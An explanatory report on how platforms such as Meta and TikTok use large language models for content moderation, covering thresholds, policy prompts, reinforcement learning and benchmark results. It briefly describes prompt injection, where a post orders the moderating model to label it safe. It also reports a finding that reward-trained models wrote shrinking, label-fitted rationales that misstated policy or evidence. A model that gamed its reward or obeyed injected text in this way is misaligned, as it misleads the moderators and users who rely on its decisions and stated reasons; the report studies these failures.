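# Language models as content moderators: standards of acceptability and who sets them

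## What is content moderation, and what do language models change?

Content moderation means deciding whether material on an online platform complies with the platform's rules, and acting on that decision. The material may be a post, a comment, a video, an advertisement or a whole account. If it breaks the rules, the platform can remove it, add a warning label, show it to fewer people or penalise the account behind it. A platform's policy consists of its written rules and the detailed guidance for applying them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its policy the Community Standards, and TikTok calls its policy the Community Guidelines.

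Large platforms carry far too much content for people to moderate alone. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) cites company figures showing that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. For years the main automated tool was the classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort content into fixed categories, and people handled the cases it could not settle. Platforms are now giving part of this work to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can take a rule written in ordinary prose and judge whether a post breaks it.

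### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a TikTok video in which a cook holding a large knife jokes about what he would like to do to his landlord. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, describes the company's moderation system in enough detail to work out how the video would be handled.

The automated checks run before anyone else can see the video. Some look for material that somebody has already identified. For images of child sexual abuse, TikTok uses lists of "hashes", which are digital fingerprints of known files. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, compile these lists. When an upload's fingerprint matches one on a list, the platform can block the file without reassessing what it shows. Similarity detection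 looks for near-copies of other videos that broke the rules. The cook's clip is new, so neither method finds a match.

Other systems search for new violations in the images, audio, title, description and keywords. TikTok has vision models that detect weapons, and one of them may well detect the knife. If the systems find no violation, the video goes up. If they find one with high confidence, they remove the video automatically, which TikTok reserves for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity. They escalate uncertain cases, meaning they pass them to a human moderator, and a video with a knife and a joke about a landlord could well be one. Software highlights the suspect frames, and the moderator considers them in context and removes the video or lets it through.

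If the moderator lets the video through, it can still be reviewed again, either because a viewer reports it or because TikTok's systems send it back to moderators after it gets a high view count. If the second moderator reads the joke as a threat, TikTok removes the video and tells the cook why. It may also issue a warning, temporarily suspend features such as direct messages, or ban the account, and it alerts the police when it sees a specific and imminent threat to life. For some kinds of content, TikTok can instead leave the video up but keep it out of the For You feed, the videos it recommends to users. The cook can appeal to a human moderator, who can put the video back.

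### Counting the errors

If the cook's joke broke no rule, taking down the video was a wrongful removal, or false positive. If it was a real threat and TikTok left the video up, that was a missed violation, or false negative. To see how researchers and platforms count these errors, imagine a site with 100,000 posts, of which 100 break its rule. An automated system removes 80 posts, 60 of which broke the rule.

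| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all content that breaks the rule | 100 of 100,000, or 0.1% |
| Wrongful removals | Removed posts that broke no rule | 20 |
| Missed violations | Rule-breaking posts left alone | 40 |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that really break the rule | 60 of 80, or 75% |
| Recall | Share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags | 60 of 100, or 60% |
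| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P+R) | 0.67 |

F1 combines precision and recall because either is easy to inflate alone. A system that removed every post would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.1% and its F1 about 0.002. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here because a system that removed nothing would be right on 99.9% of posts.

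Low prevalence also makes wrongful removals hard to avoid. A much better system that catches all 100 violations and misjudges only 1% of the 99,900 innocent posts would still wrongly remove 999 posts, so its precision would be about 9%.

Operators can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The system estimates the probability that each post breaks the rule, and the operator sets the threshold above which the system acts. If the imaginary site raised its threshold, the system might remove only 50 posts, 45 of them rightly. Precision would rise to 90% and recall would fall to 45%. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding its actions against large spam attacks, and reported raising its thresholds in 2025 in response. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*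 (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

All of these measures depend on reference labels, which are people's decisions about which posts break the rule, and those decisions can shift. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples, so users may not have posted more nudity than before. Meta also announced in the report that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence.

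### From labelled examples to a written rule

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that to build a classifier, developers collect thousands of examples, label them as safe or unsafe under a policy, and train the model on them. The classifier infers the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common, without being given the policy itself. This works well as long as the policy doesn't change. If a platform decides to tolerate violent jokes about landlords, some of the old labels become wrong, and its staff have to correct them and retrain the classifier. New kinds of harm are also hard to classify because there are few examples to train on at first.

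A platform can give a language model the rule itself. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed this in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023), when GPT-4 was its leading model. Policy experts would write a rule, compare the model's labels with their own on a small set of test cases, and reword the rule where the two disagreed. OpenAI said this would cut the process from months to hours. The technique has since become known as policy-as-prompt, after the prompt, the text that a language model receives as its instructions.

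In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for content moderation that anyone can download, run and modify. The operator supplies a piece of content and any policy they choose, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI gives the examples of a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site screening for fake reviews.

Classifiers are still useful. OpenAI acknowledges that one trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the newer model's time and computing demands make it hard to run on all of a platform's content. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI's own products use small, fast classifiers to select the relevant content and send only that to a reasoning model. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

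Language models tend to be used in the middle of the process, on cases that a classifier flags but cannot settle and that would otherwise go to a person. By May 2025, Meta was using them there to take posts out of its human review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. Language models appeal to platforms because they can take context into account. Jacobs reported that Ali Law, a TikTok policy director, told the British broadcaster LBC that older systems could identify a knife, while newer ones can work out whether it belongs to a cooking video or a violent one. A video that is both, like the imaginary cook's, would be harder to judge.

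### How far platforms have gone

Meta's shift is the best documented. In March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools were built on large language models, and named Accenture among the firms that had supplied human moderators. Meta said it would switch to a new system only after that system had consistently beaten existing methods in tests, and that people would still write the policies, decide appeals against disabled accounts and handle reports to law enforcement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that the company was changing only how it enforced its Community Standards, not the standards themselves.

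Three months later the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over half of the review requests at Meta that would otherwise have gone to people, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), a German summary of the report. Automated systems were already deciding many other cases. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the information to four people with knowledge of the matter and reports that Meta planned further reductions over the rest of the year, which could cut human review of some types of content by more than 90%. Some Meta employees objected that the rollout was too fast, that the models were blocking or hiding harmless content, and that the company lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

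TikTok has disclosed less about its use of language models. In its April 2026 California filing, the company says it is "starting to use" them, including versions that can process video. One use is to extract the factual claims from a video so that a moderator can assess them more quickly. The 97% figure for automated removals covers every automated method, so it does not show how much TikTok uses language models.

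Job losses are a poor gauge of how much moderation the models now do, because the reasons for them can be unclear, as they are at TikTok. In 2025 the company put more than 400 London jobs at risk in a restructuring that accompanied greater investment in AI moderation. Chi Onwurah, the chair of a parliamentary committee, called it "deeply concerning" that TikTok could not show that users would be no worse off, as Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reported. TikTok made more cuts to trust and safety teams in several countries in July 2026. In The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026), the company said it was centralising its workforce and did not attribute the cuts to AI. A month later it announced that it would close its Nashville office and lay off 250 employees, including moderation staff, according to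 Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*.

A major reason to release a model openly is that smaller companies can then use the same approach without building their own. The chat platform Discord was an early tester of gpt-oss-safeguard.

### The reasons for the shift

The companies give scale as their first reason for using language models, and for Meta this includes languages. Meta says that it previously covered around 80 languages, that the new systems work in those spoken by 98% of people online, and that it can increase capacity in any of them as needed. Speed matters most when a new scam or piece of slang appears and companies have to update the policy. Saving money is another reason, though the companies discuss it less. The Financial Times' sources expected Meta to save billions of dollars a year and saw the savings as a way to help fund its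 AI spending, but Meta disputes this account.

Consistency was a major argument in OpenAI's 2023 proposal. Human moderators interpret long policies differently, and some take longer than others to absorb a change, so similar posts can receive different decisions. A single model working from a single text should reduce that variation. But if the model misreads a rule, the error can affect every similar post on the platform, rather than only those in one moderator's queue.

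Moderation can also harm the people who do it. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that the material included large amounts of pornography, as well as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm, accidents and cruelty to animals. OpenAI cites emotional exhaustion and psychological stress among moderators as a reason to automate, and there is some evidence that automation reduces their exposure to such material. TikTok reports that the number of videos its moderators removed as shocking or graphic fell by 60% in 2024 as automated systems took on more of them.

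Some of the exposure to extreme content moves to the people who label the examples from which models learn, though. RMIT University's *The Repost* (2026) describes a 2023 Time magazine investigation into Kenyan contractors who earned less than $2 an hour labelling some of the most extreme content used to train an earlier ChatGPT model. Such jobs are also precarious. In February 2026 Meta abruptly ended a contract, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work.

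None of these arguments settles whose idea of "acceptable" the model applies. Meta says that its own experts write the Community Standards and that it checks each system against its most experienced reviewers before deployment. But a written rule against threats does not determine whether a cook's joke about his landlord is a threat. Where a human moderator would use judgment, a language model relies on what it learned in training, which OpenAI warned in 2023 could include undesired biases. Meta's system was trained partly on past decisions by human reviewers in appeals, and heise reports that the underlying model was at first Google's Gemini. Meta has since told its staff to switch to Muse Spark, so a model trained by Meta rather than Google now applies the same Community Standards.

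## How does a language model decide whether a post breaks a rule?

To judge a post, a language model needs a prompt with three parts: an instruction, the policy and the content. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the format they used at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. The instruction states the task, and the policy is a series of steps, each with a question to answer. The content can include text, images, and the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. The model responds with written reasoning and a label of "violation" or "no violation", which has a probability.

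The probability comes from how language models produce text. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt ends by asking whether the post breaks the rule, the operator can look up the probability that the next token is "Yes". The system compares this probability with its threshold. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues at Google (2024) used a single prompt for several purposes by changing the threshold.

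### A quoted slur

Suppose a woman posts that a man on the bus called her brother a slur. She spells the word out and adds that nobody should have to hear it. (The probabilities in this example are invented.)

If the prompt gives only the category name "hate speech", the model has to rely on what it learned about hate speech in training. The post contains a slur and describes abuse, both of which are common in hate speech, so the model might put p at 0.7.

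Now suppose the prompt contains the rule, its purpose and its exceptions. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy prohibits slurs, but allows people to repeat them "in order to condemn the speech or report on it", and to use them about themselves or in an empowering way. The platform might add that the rule exists to protect people from attacks on who they are. The model can then reason that the post repeats somebody else's slur, that the author objects to it, and that the exception therefore applies. The probability might fall to 0.3, but probably not to zero, because some people disguise abuse as quotation.

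Language models can confuse quoting a hateful claim with making one. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested GPT-4 on replies that rebut hateful claims, often by repeating them. The model labelled 8.89% of these replies as hate speech. When the researchers explained the difference between using words and mentioning them, gave examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the figure dropped to 1.55%. The share of real hate speech that GPT-4 caught also fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6%. Replies with quotation marks tended to be misclassified more often than those without, although writers use quotation marks to signal that the words are not their own.

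Detail in the policy still matters for models newer than GPT-4. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), newer models flagged roughly half as many posts from the social network Bluesky when given category labels with detailed rules as when given the labels alone.

### Where the threshold comes from

Whether the woman's post stays up at p = 0.3 depends on the threshold, and a platform can derive the threshold from the costs of its two kinds of error. Let W be the cost of a wrongful removal and M the cost of a missed violation, in any common unit. If the system removes the post, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is pM. Removal is the cheaper choice when pM > (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

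p > W / (W + M)

The model's estimate for the woman's post is 0.3. If a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, then W = 1, M = 4 and the threshold is 0.2, so the post comes down. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, then W = 4, M = 1 and the threshold is 0.8, so the post stays up.

The threshold is therefore a value judgment. However well a model reads posts, the platform has to decide how bad it is to silence someone who is complaining about racism, compared with leaving a racist insult online. It could reasonably weigh the two kinds of mistake differently for death threats and for rude jokes.

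The formula also works only if p is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the posts scored at 0.3 break the rule. If the model is overconfident, the platform can carefully choose how much weight to give each kind of error and still get a different balance of errors from the one it wanted.

Judgments about which mistakes are worse also enter through the wording of the prompt, where they are harder to spot and influence the label before any threshold applies. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, found that models tend to sort a post into the first category that fits. Drawing partly on their experience running safety teams at OpenAI and Meta, they advise moving a category further up the document if missing it would be especially harmful. A sample spam policy in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) instructs the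 model to lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear, but to give anything involving fraud the highest level.

### Writing a policy for a machine

Policy-as-prompt relies on the wording of a short text to convey the whole policy. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that a prompt lacks a safeguard that a classifier's training data has. Some labellers misunderstand the policy, but their mistakes partly average out over thousands of examples.

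Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's wording matters, using 2,115 real requests for playlists that moderators had labelled. They rewrote the policy in several styles without changing its meaning and gave each version to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A structured version with bullet points did best and a wordy one did worst. The most worrying result was that a version with altered punctuation and a more concise version gave different labels to some of the same requests, even though their average accuracies were 78.90% and 78.97%, a difference well within chance. A platform that checked only its overall accuracy would see no change after such an edit, while some of its users would get a different decision for no reason that anyone could explain.

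OpenAI recommends dividing a policy prompt into instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and borderline examples. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. In its early tests, prompts of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although its gpt-oss-safeguard model can handle around 10,000. Platform policies are often far longer. Majumdar and colleagues count more than 26,000 words in Meta's.

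A platform therefore has to split its policy up or shorten it, and shortening can change the rule. When Thomas and colleagues put 40 clauses from four policies into one prompt, accuracy fell for all four. It fell most for election misinformation, which came last in the prompt. With the larger of their two models, accuracy on that policy dropped from 98.3% to 84.6%. For a trial on live content, they simplified the clauses to catch as many violations as possible. For example, a ban on dehumanising or stereotyping people because of their race could become a ban on talking about a person's race. They accepted these broader rules because human raters would catch the false positives. Without the raters, using the same prompt would have meant enforcing a much harsher rule than the one Google had published.

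Other instructions may also compete with the policy. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that model suppliers add their own instructions, which models are supposed to rank above anything a platform writes. A post can even contain text aimed at the model, such as an order to label it safe, an attack known as prompt injection. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a written prompt cannot guarantee how a model will behave, and that models should only assist human moderators. The paper argues from earlier research and includes no moderation experiment, so it explains how a policy could fail but not how often it does.

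When a decision is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the policy was badly worded or the model misinterpreted it. Palla and colleagues suggest that platforms keep a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to a prompt and the reason for it, much as programmers track changes to code.

### Past decisions, fine-tuning and guard models

A platform can add past decisions to the prompt as examples. Thomas and colleagues used five at a time, comparing hand-picked examples with the five most similar comments from a set of rated comments. The similar comments usually worked better. For harassment, they raised the larger model's accuracy from 86.2% to 90.1%. But the method depends on the past decisions being right. When the researchers reversed the verdict on one of the five examples, accuracy on election misinformation fell from 98.2% to 94.0%. More recently, Majumdar and colleagues found that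 the best results from examples and from written rules were about equal, but examples cost more to run.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers train it on many correctly labeled posts, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it reproduces the labels. This usually improves accuracy, but it ties the model, like a classifier, to the policy behind the labels.

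Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, measured what happens when the policy changes. They work at Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social platform, and collected 50,000 of its posts that might stir up hostility between men and women. Moderators sorted the posts into four risk levels under one policy, then again under a revised policy with new exemptions, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The researchers' system, CaseLaw, treats past decisions as precedents. It extracts the main claim and the riskiest phrases from a new post, finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000, and counts the label of each case that is similar enough as a vote. To change the policy, staff change the labels in the library.

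| Method | Average precision, old policy | Average precision, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% | 45.9% |
| Prompt with a fixed set of past cases | 64.9% | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% |
| Fine-tuned model with editable examples | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard | 58.8% | 50.3% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% |

The fine-tuned model lost 12 points of precision, while CaseLaw lost fewer than two. The comparison somewhat favors CaseLaw, because its library received the new labels, which people had to produce. The company that built the winning system also ran the test, which covered one kind of content on one platform. Even so, the simplest form of policy-as-prompt came last under both policies, although it is easy to update.

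Llama Guard, in the table, is a guard model from Meta, meaning a language model trained to label content as safe or unsafe under a list of harms. OpenAI describes Llama Guard and similar models as "prebaked" because they come with their own definitions of "unsafe". Many guard models were built to check conversations with chatbots. *PolicyMem* (2026) lists Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard among those that screen both users' prompts and the chatbot's replies.

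Specialised moderation models can be a poor fit for social media. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested several systems on reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostility. WildGuard flagged every example as a harmful request, perhaps partly because the posts were not requests. Across the study, neither general-purpose nor specialised models had a consistent advantage. On a random sample of Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues recorded an F1 of 0.14 for Llama Guard, against 0.44 for the general model from which Meta built it. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

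gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard model that takes its list of harms from the operator. It still has to learn how to apply a policy, though. OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding the model when its labels matched those of human experts. A platform that writes its own rule may therefore also inherit something of how OpenAI's experts interpret rules. It can now get the rule from OpenAI as well: in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), the company published ready-made policies on teenage safety as prompts for the model.

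### Reinforcement learning at Meta

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, which makes it more likely to produce them. This differs from supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy answers that people have supplied. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues published the most detailed account of reinforcement learning's use in moderation. They trained small open models from the Qwen family on three tasks from Meta's production systems. They don't name the tasks, but each required the model to decide whether something broke a policy.

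The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares a model's answers with one another. ("Policy" in this name means the model's behaviour, not a platform's rules.) The model answers the same prompt several times and each answer i receives a reward R_i. Its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model answers four times, and only one answer has the right label and earns a reward of 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the labels teach the model nothing.

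The main finding was that this kind of training needs far fewer labels. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands, which Liu and colleagues describe as a gain in data efficiency of more than ten times. On one task, they improved on this by having a model answer each of 677 examples six times and keeping only the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 for all 677, and performed about as well as supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset. The paper's figure of 100 times comes from this result. The selection probably worked because, under the formula, an example on which every answer agrees contributes little.

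Expert labels are slow to produce. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples themselves, then spend a couple of months training reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Reinforcement learning could let the company skip much of this work and adapt a model to a new policy sooner. But if 61 examples are enough to train a model, the few people who labelled them have a lot of influence over what it removes, and a mistake in one label has a larger effect.

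Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the models' consistency more than their ability. On one task, a fine-tuned model's single answer was right 72% of the time before reinforcement learning and 82% after. When the researchers instead sampled 32 answers and counted a case as correct if at least half were right, the score started at 77% and rose by six points. Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model select good answers it could already produce.

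It also caused a problem with the probabilities. A model that reasons first has usually stated its conclusion before it writes the label, so the label's probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1. With scores bunched at the ends, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 give almost the same decisions, and the platform loses its means of trading one error for the other. The researchers' remedy was to have the model reason about the post several times and average the results:

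p = average of P(violation | prompt, reasoning) over many samples of reasoning

If four attempts give scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.99, the average is 0.74, which is less certain than any of the four scores. On one task, averaging raised recall at 90% precision by about five percentage points, and 32 samples did no better than four. On another task, a different method raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59. The model gave a first decision, answered some narrower questions about the evidence, such as whether the content included a web address, and then gave a final decision.

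### What a stated reason is worth

One attraction of using a language model is that it can explain its decisions, so a moderator, a user or an auditor can read why a post was removed. But training can weaken these explanations. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model essentially for getting the final label right, it learned to earn the reward with less reasoning. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were nearly empty.

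The measured rate of factual errors in the explanations fell only because shorter explanations contained fewer statements that could be false. The models did not get better at basing their reasoning on the post and the policy, and they increasingly wrote rationales to fit the expected label. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand kept the explanations orderly, but it also led to more plausible, well-structured explanations that misstated the policy or the evidence.

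Liu and colleagues responded by giving equal weight to rewards for the right label, the right format, a suitable length and the quality of the reasoning. A second language model or a person scored the reasoning against a checklist. For a profile-matching task, the checklist might include whether the reasoning had compared the two profile pictures correctly. On one task the full set of rewards raised F1 by 12 to 13 points over rewards for label and format alone, though the confidence intervals were wide. *BLM-Guard* (2026), a system for moderating video advertisements, combines similar rewards for correctness, for format and for reasoning that follows stated principles.

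These rewards improve explanations but do not make them reliable accounts of why the model chose a label. A judge can check that an explanation agrees with the policy and the post, but it cannot determine from the text alone whether the model would have chosen the same label without that reasoning. OpenAI says that requiring a rationale makes gpt-oss-safeguard reason more carefully, which may well be true, but its guide also advises asking the model to decide first and then briefly justify the decision. If a platform tells the woman on the bus that it removed her post because she "attacked a protected group", she learns which rule it applied but not necessarily what in her post triggered the removal.

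A better test is to change the detail that the explanation cites and run the model again. If the woman's post gets the same label without the slur, the slur was not the reason for the label.

### Which cases go to people

Platforms can add human review to the cost calculation. Let H be the cost of reviewing a post, and assume for simplicity that the reviewer is always right. Review has a lower expected cost than leaving the post up when pM > H, and a lower expected cost than removing it when (1 − p)W > H. With W = 1, M = 4 and H = 0.2, posts with p below 0.05 stay up, posts with p above 0.8 come down, and those in between go to a reviewer, including the woman's post at 0.3. This middle band narrows as H rises. At H = 0.8, its two edges meet at the original threshold of 0.2, and no posts go to review.

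Uncertainty about the label is only one reason to escalate a post to a human. Lu and colleagues' system also does so when no past case is similar enough to count toward the decision, which catches content that is new rather than borderline. OpenAI suggests writing an escalation path into the policy for ambiguous cases, especially where regions or languages differ. Thomas and colleagues recommend never sending a user's appeal back to the model that made the decision.

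Cost and speed also affect how a model reaches its decision. In some cases OpenAI lets the user continue while its slower reasoning model works, then steps in if the model finds a violation. *LPG* (2026) saves time by limiting a guard model to three fixed stages of reasoning, in which it examines the intent behind the content and then checks only the policies that seem relevant.

The Google study by Thomas and colleagues gives an early and unusually clear account of how models and human raters can share the work. Its accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest because it used PaLM 2, a model Google has long since replaced. The study describes five ways to use a model. The model can clear acceptable posts from the queue, as Meta's models were doing by 2025, or act on obvious violations without waiting for a person. It can handle a whole queue by itself. It can also check human decisions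 and request another opinion when it disagrees, or highlight passages for a human rater to examine.

A model could safely do more alone for some rules than for others. At 95% precision in a simulated queue, it could act on 99.7% of election misinformation but only 60.6% of hate speech. These figures are too favorable, because half of the posts in the simulation broke the rule. If only one post in ten did, the same error rates would reduce the precision for hate speech to about 69%.

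Google's live queue was closer to that, since about 90% of the user reports in it were mistaken. The researchers ran the model on 2,700 English-language items over 30 days without letting it affect any decisions. They estimated that it could have removed 41.5% of the items from the raters' workload while still sending them 95.1% of the violations. The other 4.9% would have stayed up without a rater reviewing them.

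In a separate trial, the model highlighted the words that seemed most relevant to its verdict, and the raters made the decision. Their precision rose by 11 percentage points and their recall by 9, with no significant change in how long they took. The raters had volunteered for the feature, and the study compared their results with those from their previous two weeks of work, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Thomas and colleagues also warn that such help could bias raters towards agreeing with the model.

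Human review also depends on how much of a post the reviewer can see. In one case before the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, Meta's automated systems had flagged one image in an Instagram post of eight. The image contained slurs, which the post used to condemn the Argentine government. The systems sent the image to a moderator who could not see the other seven, and the moderator removed it. A second reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. Meta restored the image only after the Board selected the case. The Board found that the post had been protected by the exceptions for condemning slurs and for using them in an empowering way.

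## How often is the model right, and by whose measure?

A moderation system's accuracy is how often its decisions match reference labels supplied by somebody else. Whoever supplies those labels decides what counts as a mistake, and the choice of test posts can change the result just as much.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports that earlier language models gave useful but uneven results across rules and online communities. The most informative public test of newer models is ModerationBench, which Majumdar and colleagues released in September 2026. It consists of 4,000 posts from Bluesky. Because Bluesky makes its posts and moderation labels public, the researchers could compare language models with the moderation system Bluesky uses.

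### Four thousand posts from Bluesky

The benchmark has four sets of 1,000 posts:

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share they judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Sampled from all posts, March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Labelled by Bluesky, in equal numbers from nine categories | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Not labelled by Bluesky, but very similar to posts that were | 34.6% |
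| Safe | From verified accounts of news organisations, universities, governments and similar bodies | 0% |

The near-moderated set shows that Bluesky misses some violations, but it cannot show how many. The researchers built it by searching 40 million posts for the closest unlabelled match to each moderated one, so its posts were more likely than most to be violations.

Two of the paper's authors independently labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements. They were not expert moderators. They followed Bluesky's published definitions and added their own rules for borderline cases such as artistic nudity. "Unsafe" means that a post needs one of Bluesky's labels, which include "rude" and "nudity", but not necessarily that it is banned. Bluesky allows consensual adult content, for example, if it carries the right label. A wrongful flag in this test might therefore mean an unnecessary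 warning rather than a removal.

In some tests, the researchers gave the models only short definitions of the labels (242 words). In others, they added Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words), which explain the purpose of the rules, or detailed rules on what each label covers (1,198 words), or both. Bluesky does not publish the detailed rules that its human moderators follow, so the researchers wrote an approximation. For the labels that Bluesky applies automatically, they asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to draft rules from the documentation of Hive, the company that supplies Bluesky's image classifier.

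These are the results on random posts for four general-purpose models with all three kinds of instruction. Gemma and Qwen are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The last two columns convert the published rates into approximate numbers of posts, assuming 27 violations in 1,000.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Violations caught | Posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
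| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 18 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 18 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 17 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 16 | 35 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 3 | 0 |

The published recall figures fit 24 violations better than 27, so the real numbers were probably slightly lower. Either way, Gemini and GPT-5.6 caught nearly the same number of violations and differed mainly in how many innocent posts they flagged.

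### Why a better score can mean more wrongful flags

Gemini's F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, yet Gemini wrongly flagged about 15 posts and Bluesky's system wrongly flagged none. The formula for F1 can be rewritten to show why:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + wrongly flagged + missed)

This gives 36 / (36 + 15 + 9), or 0.60, for Gemini and 6 / (6 + 0 + 24), or 0.20, for Bluesky's system, which is close to the published 0.22. Both systems made about 24 mistakes. Gemini scores higher because it caught six times as many violations, and F1 doesn't count the posts without violations that a system leaves alone.

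If W is again the harm done by a wrongful flag and M the harm done by a missed violation, Gemini's mistakes do 15W + 9M of harm and those of Bluesky's system do 24M. Gemini does less harm only if M is greater than W. GPT-5.6's mistakes do 35W + 11M of harm, so it does less harm than Bluesky's system only if a missed violation is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful flag. Most people would probably accept that ratio for death threats, but perhaps not for rudeness.

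Bluesky's perfect precision is based on only three flagged posts. A system that wrongly flagged posts 30% of the time would still get three flags in a row right about a third of the time. The moderated posts are a better check, and the researchers disagreed with about one in six of Bluesky's labels on them. That may overstate its usual error rate, because the sample gave equal weight to all nine categories, including rudeness and intolerance, where people disagree most.

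Part of the gap in recall comes from Bluesky's choice of thresholds. Its software applies the self-harm label only when Hive's classifier gives an image a score of at least 0.96, and the sexual activity label only at 0.90 or above. Lower thresholds would raise recall, but they would not catch abuse in text, since the classifier examines images and video frames. Human moderators apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

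Even a small error rate can affect many people on a large platform. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from ten months of 2025. At the rates in the table, Gemini would have caught about 20 million violations, compared with three million for Bluesky's system, but its 1.5% error rate would also have wrongly flagged about 17 million posts. These estimates are rough because they are based on a handful of errors.

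As with Google's simulated queue, the same model has higher precision on a test with a larger share of violations. Mazzoni and Failla combined ModerationBench's four sets into one of 3,689 posts, of which 30% were unsafe. If Gemini caught 67% of violations and wrongly flagged 1.5% of innocent posts there too, its precision would be 95% instead of 55%. Actual precision also depends on how difficult the innocent posts are to classify. On the near-moderated set, where 35% of posts were unsafe, Gemini's precision was 80%, probably because the innocent posts closely resembled violations.

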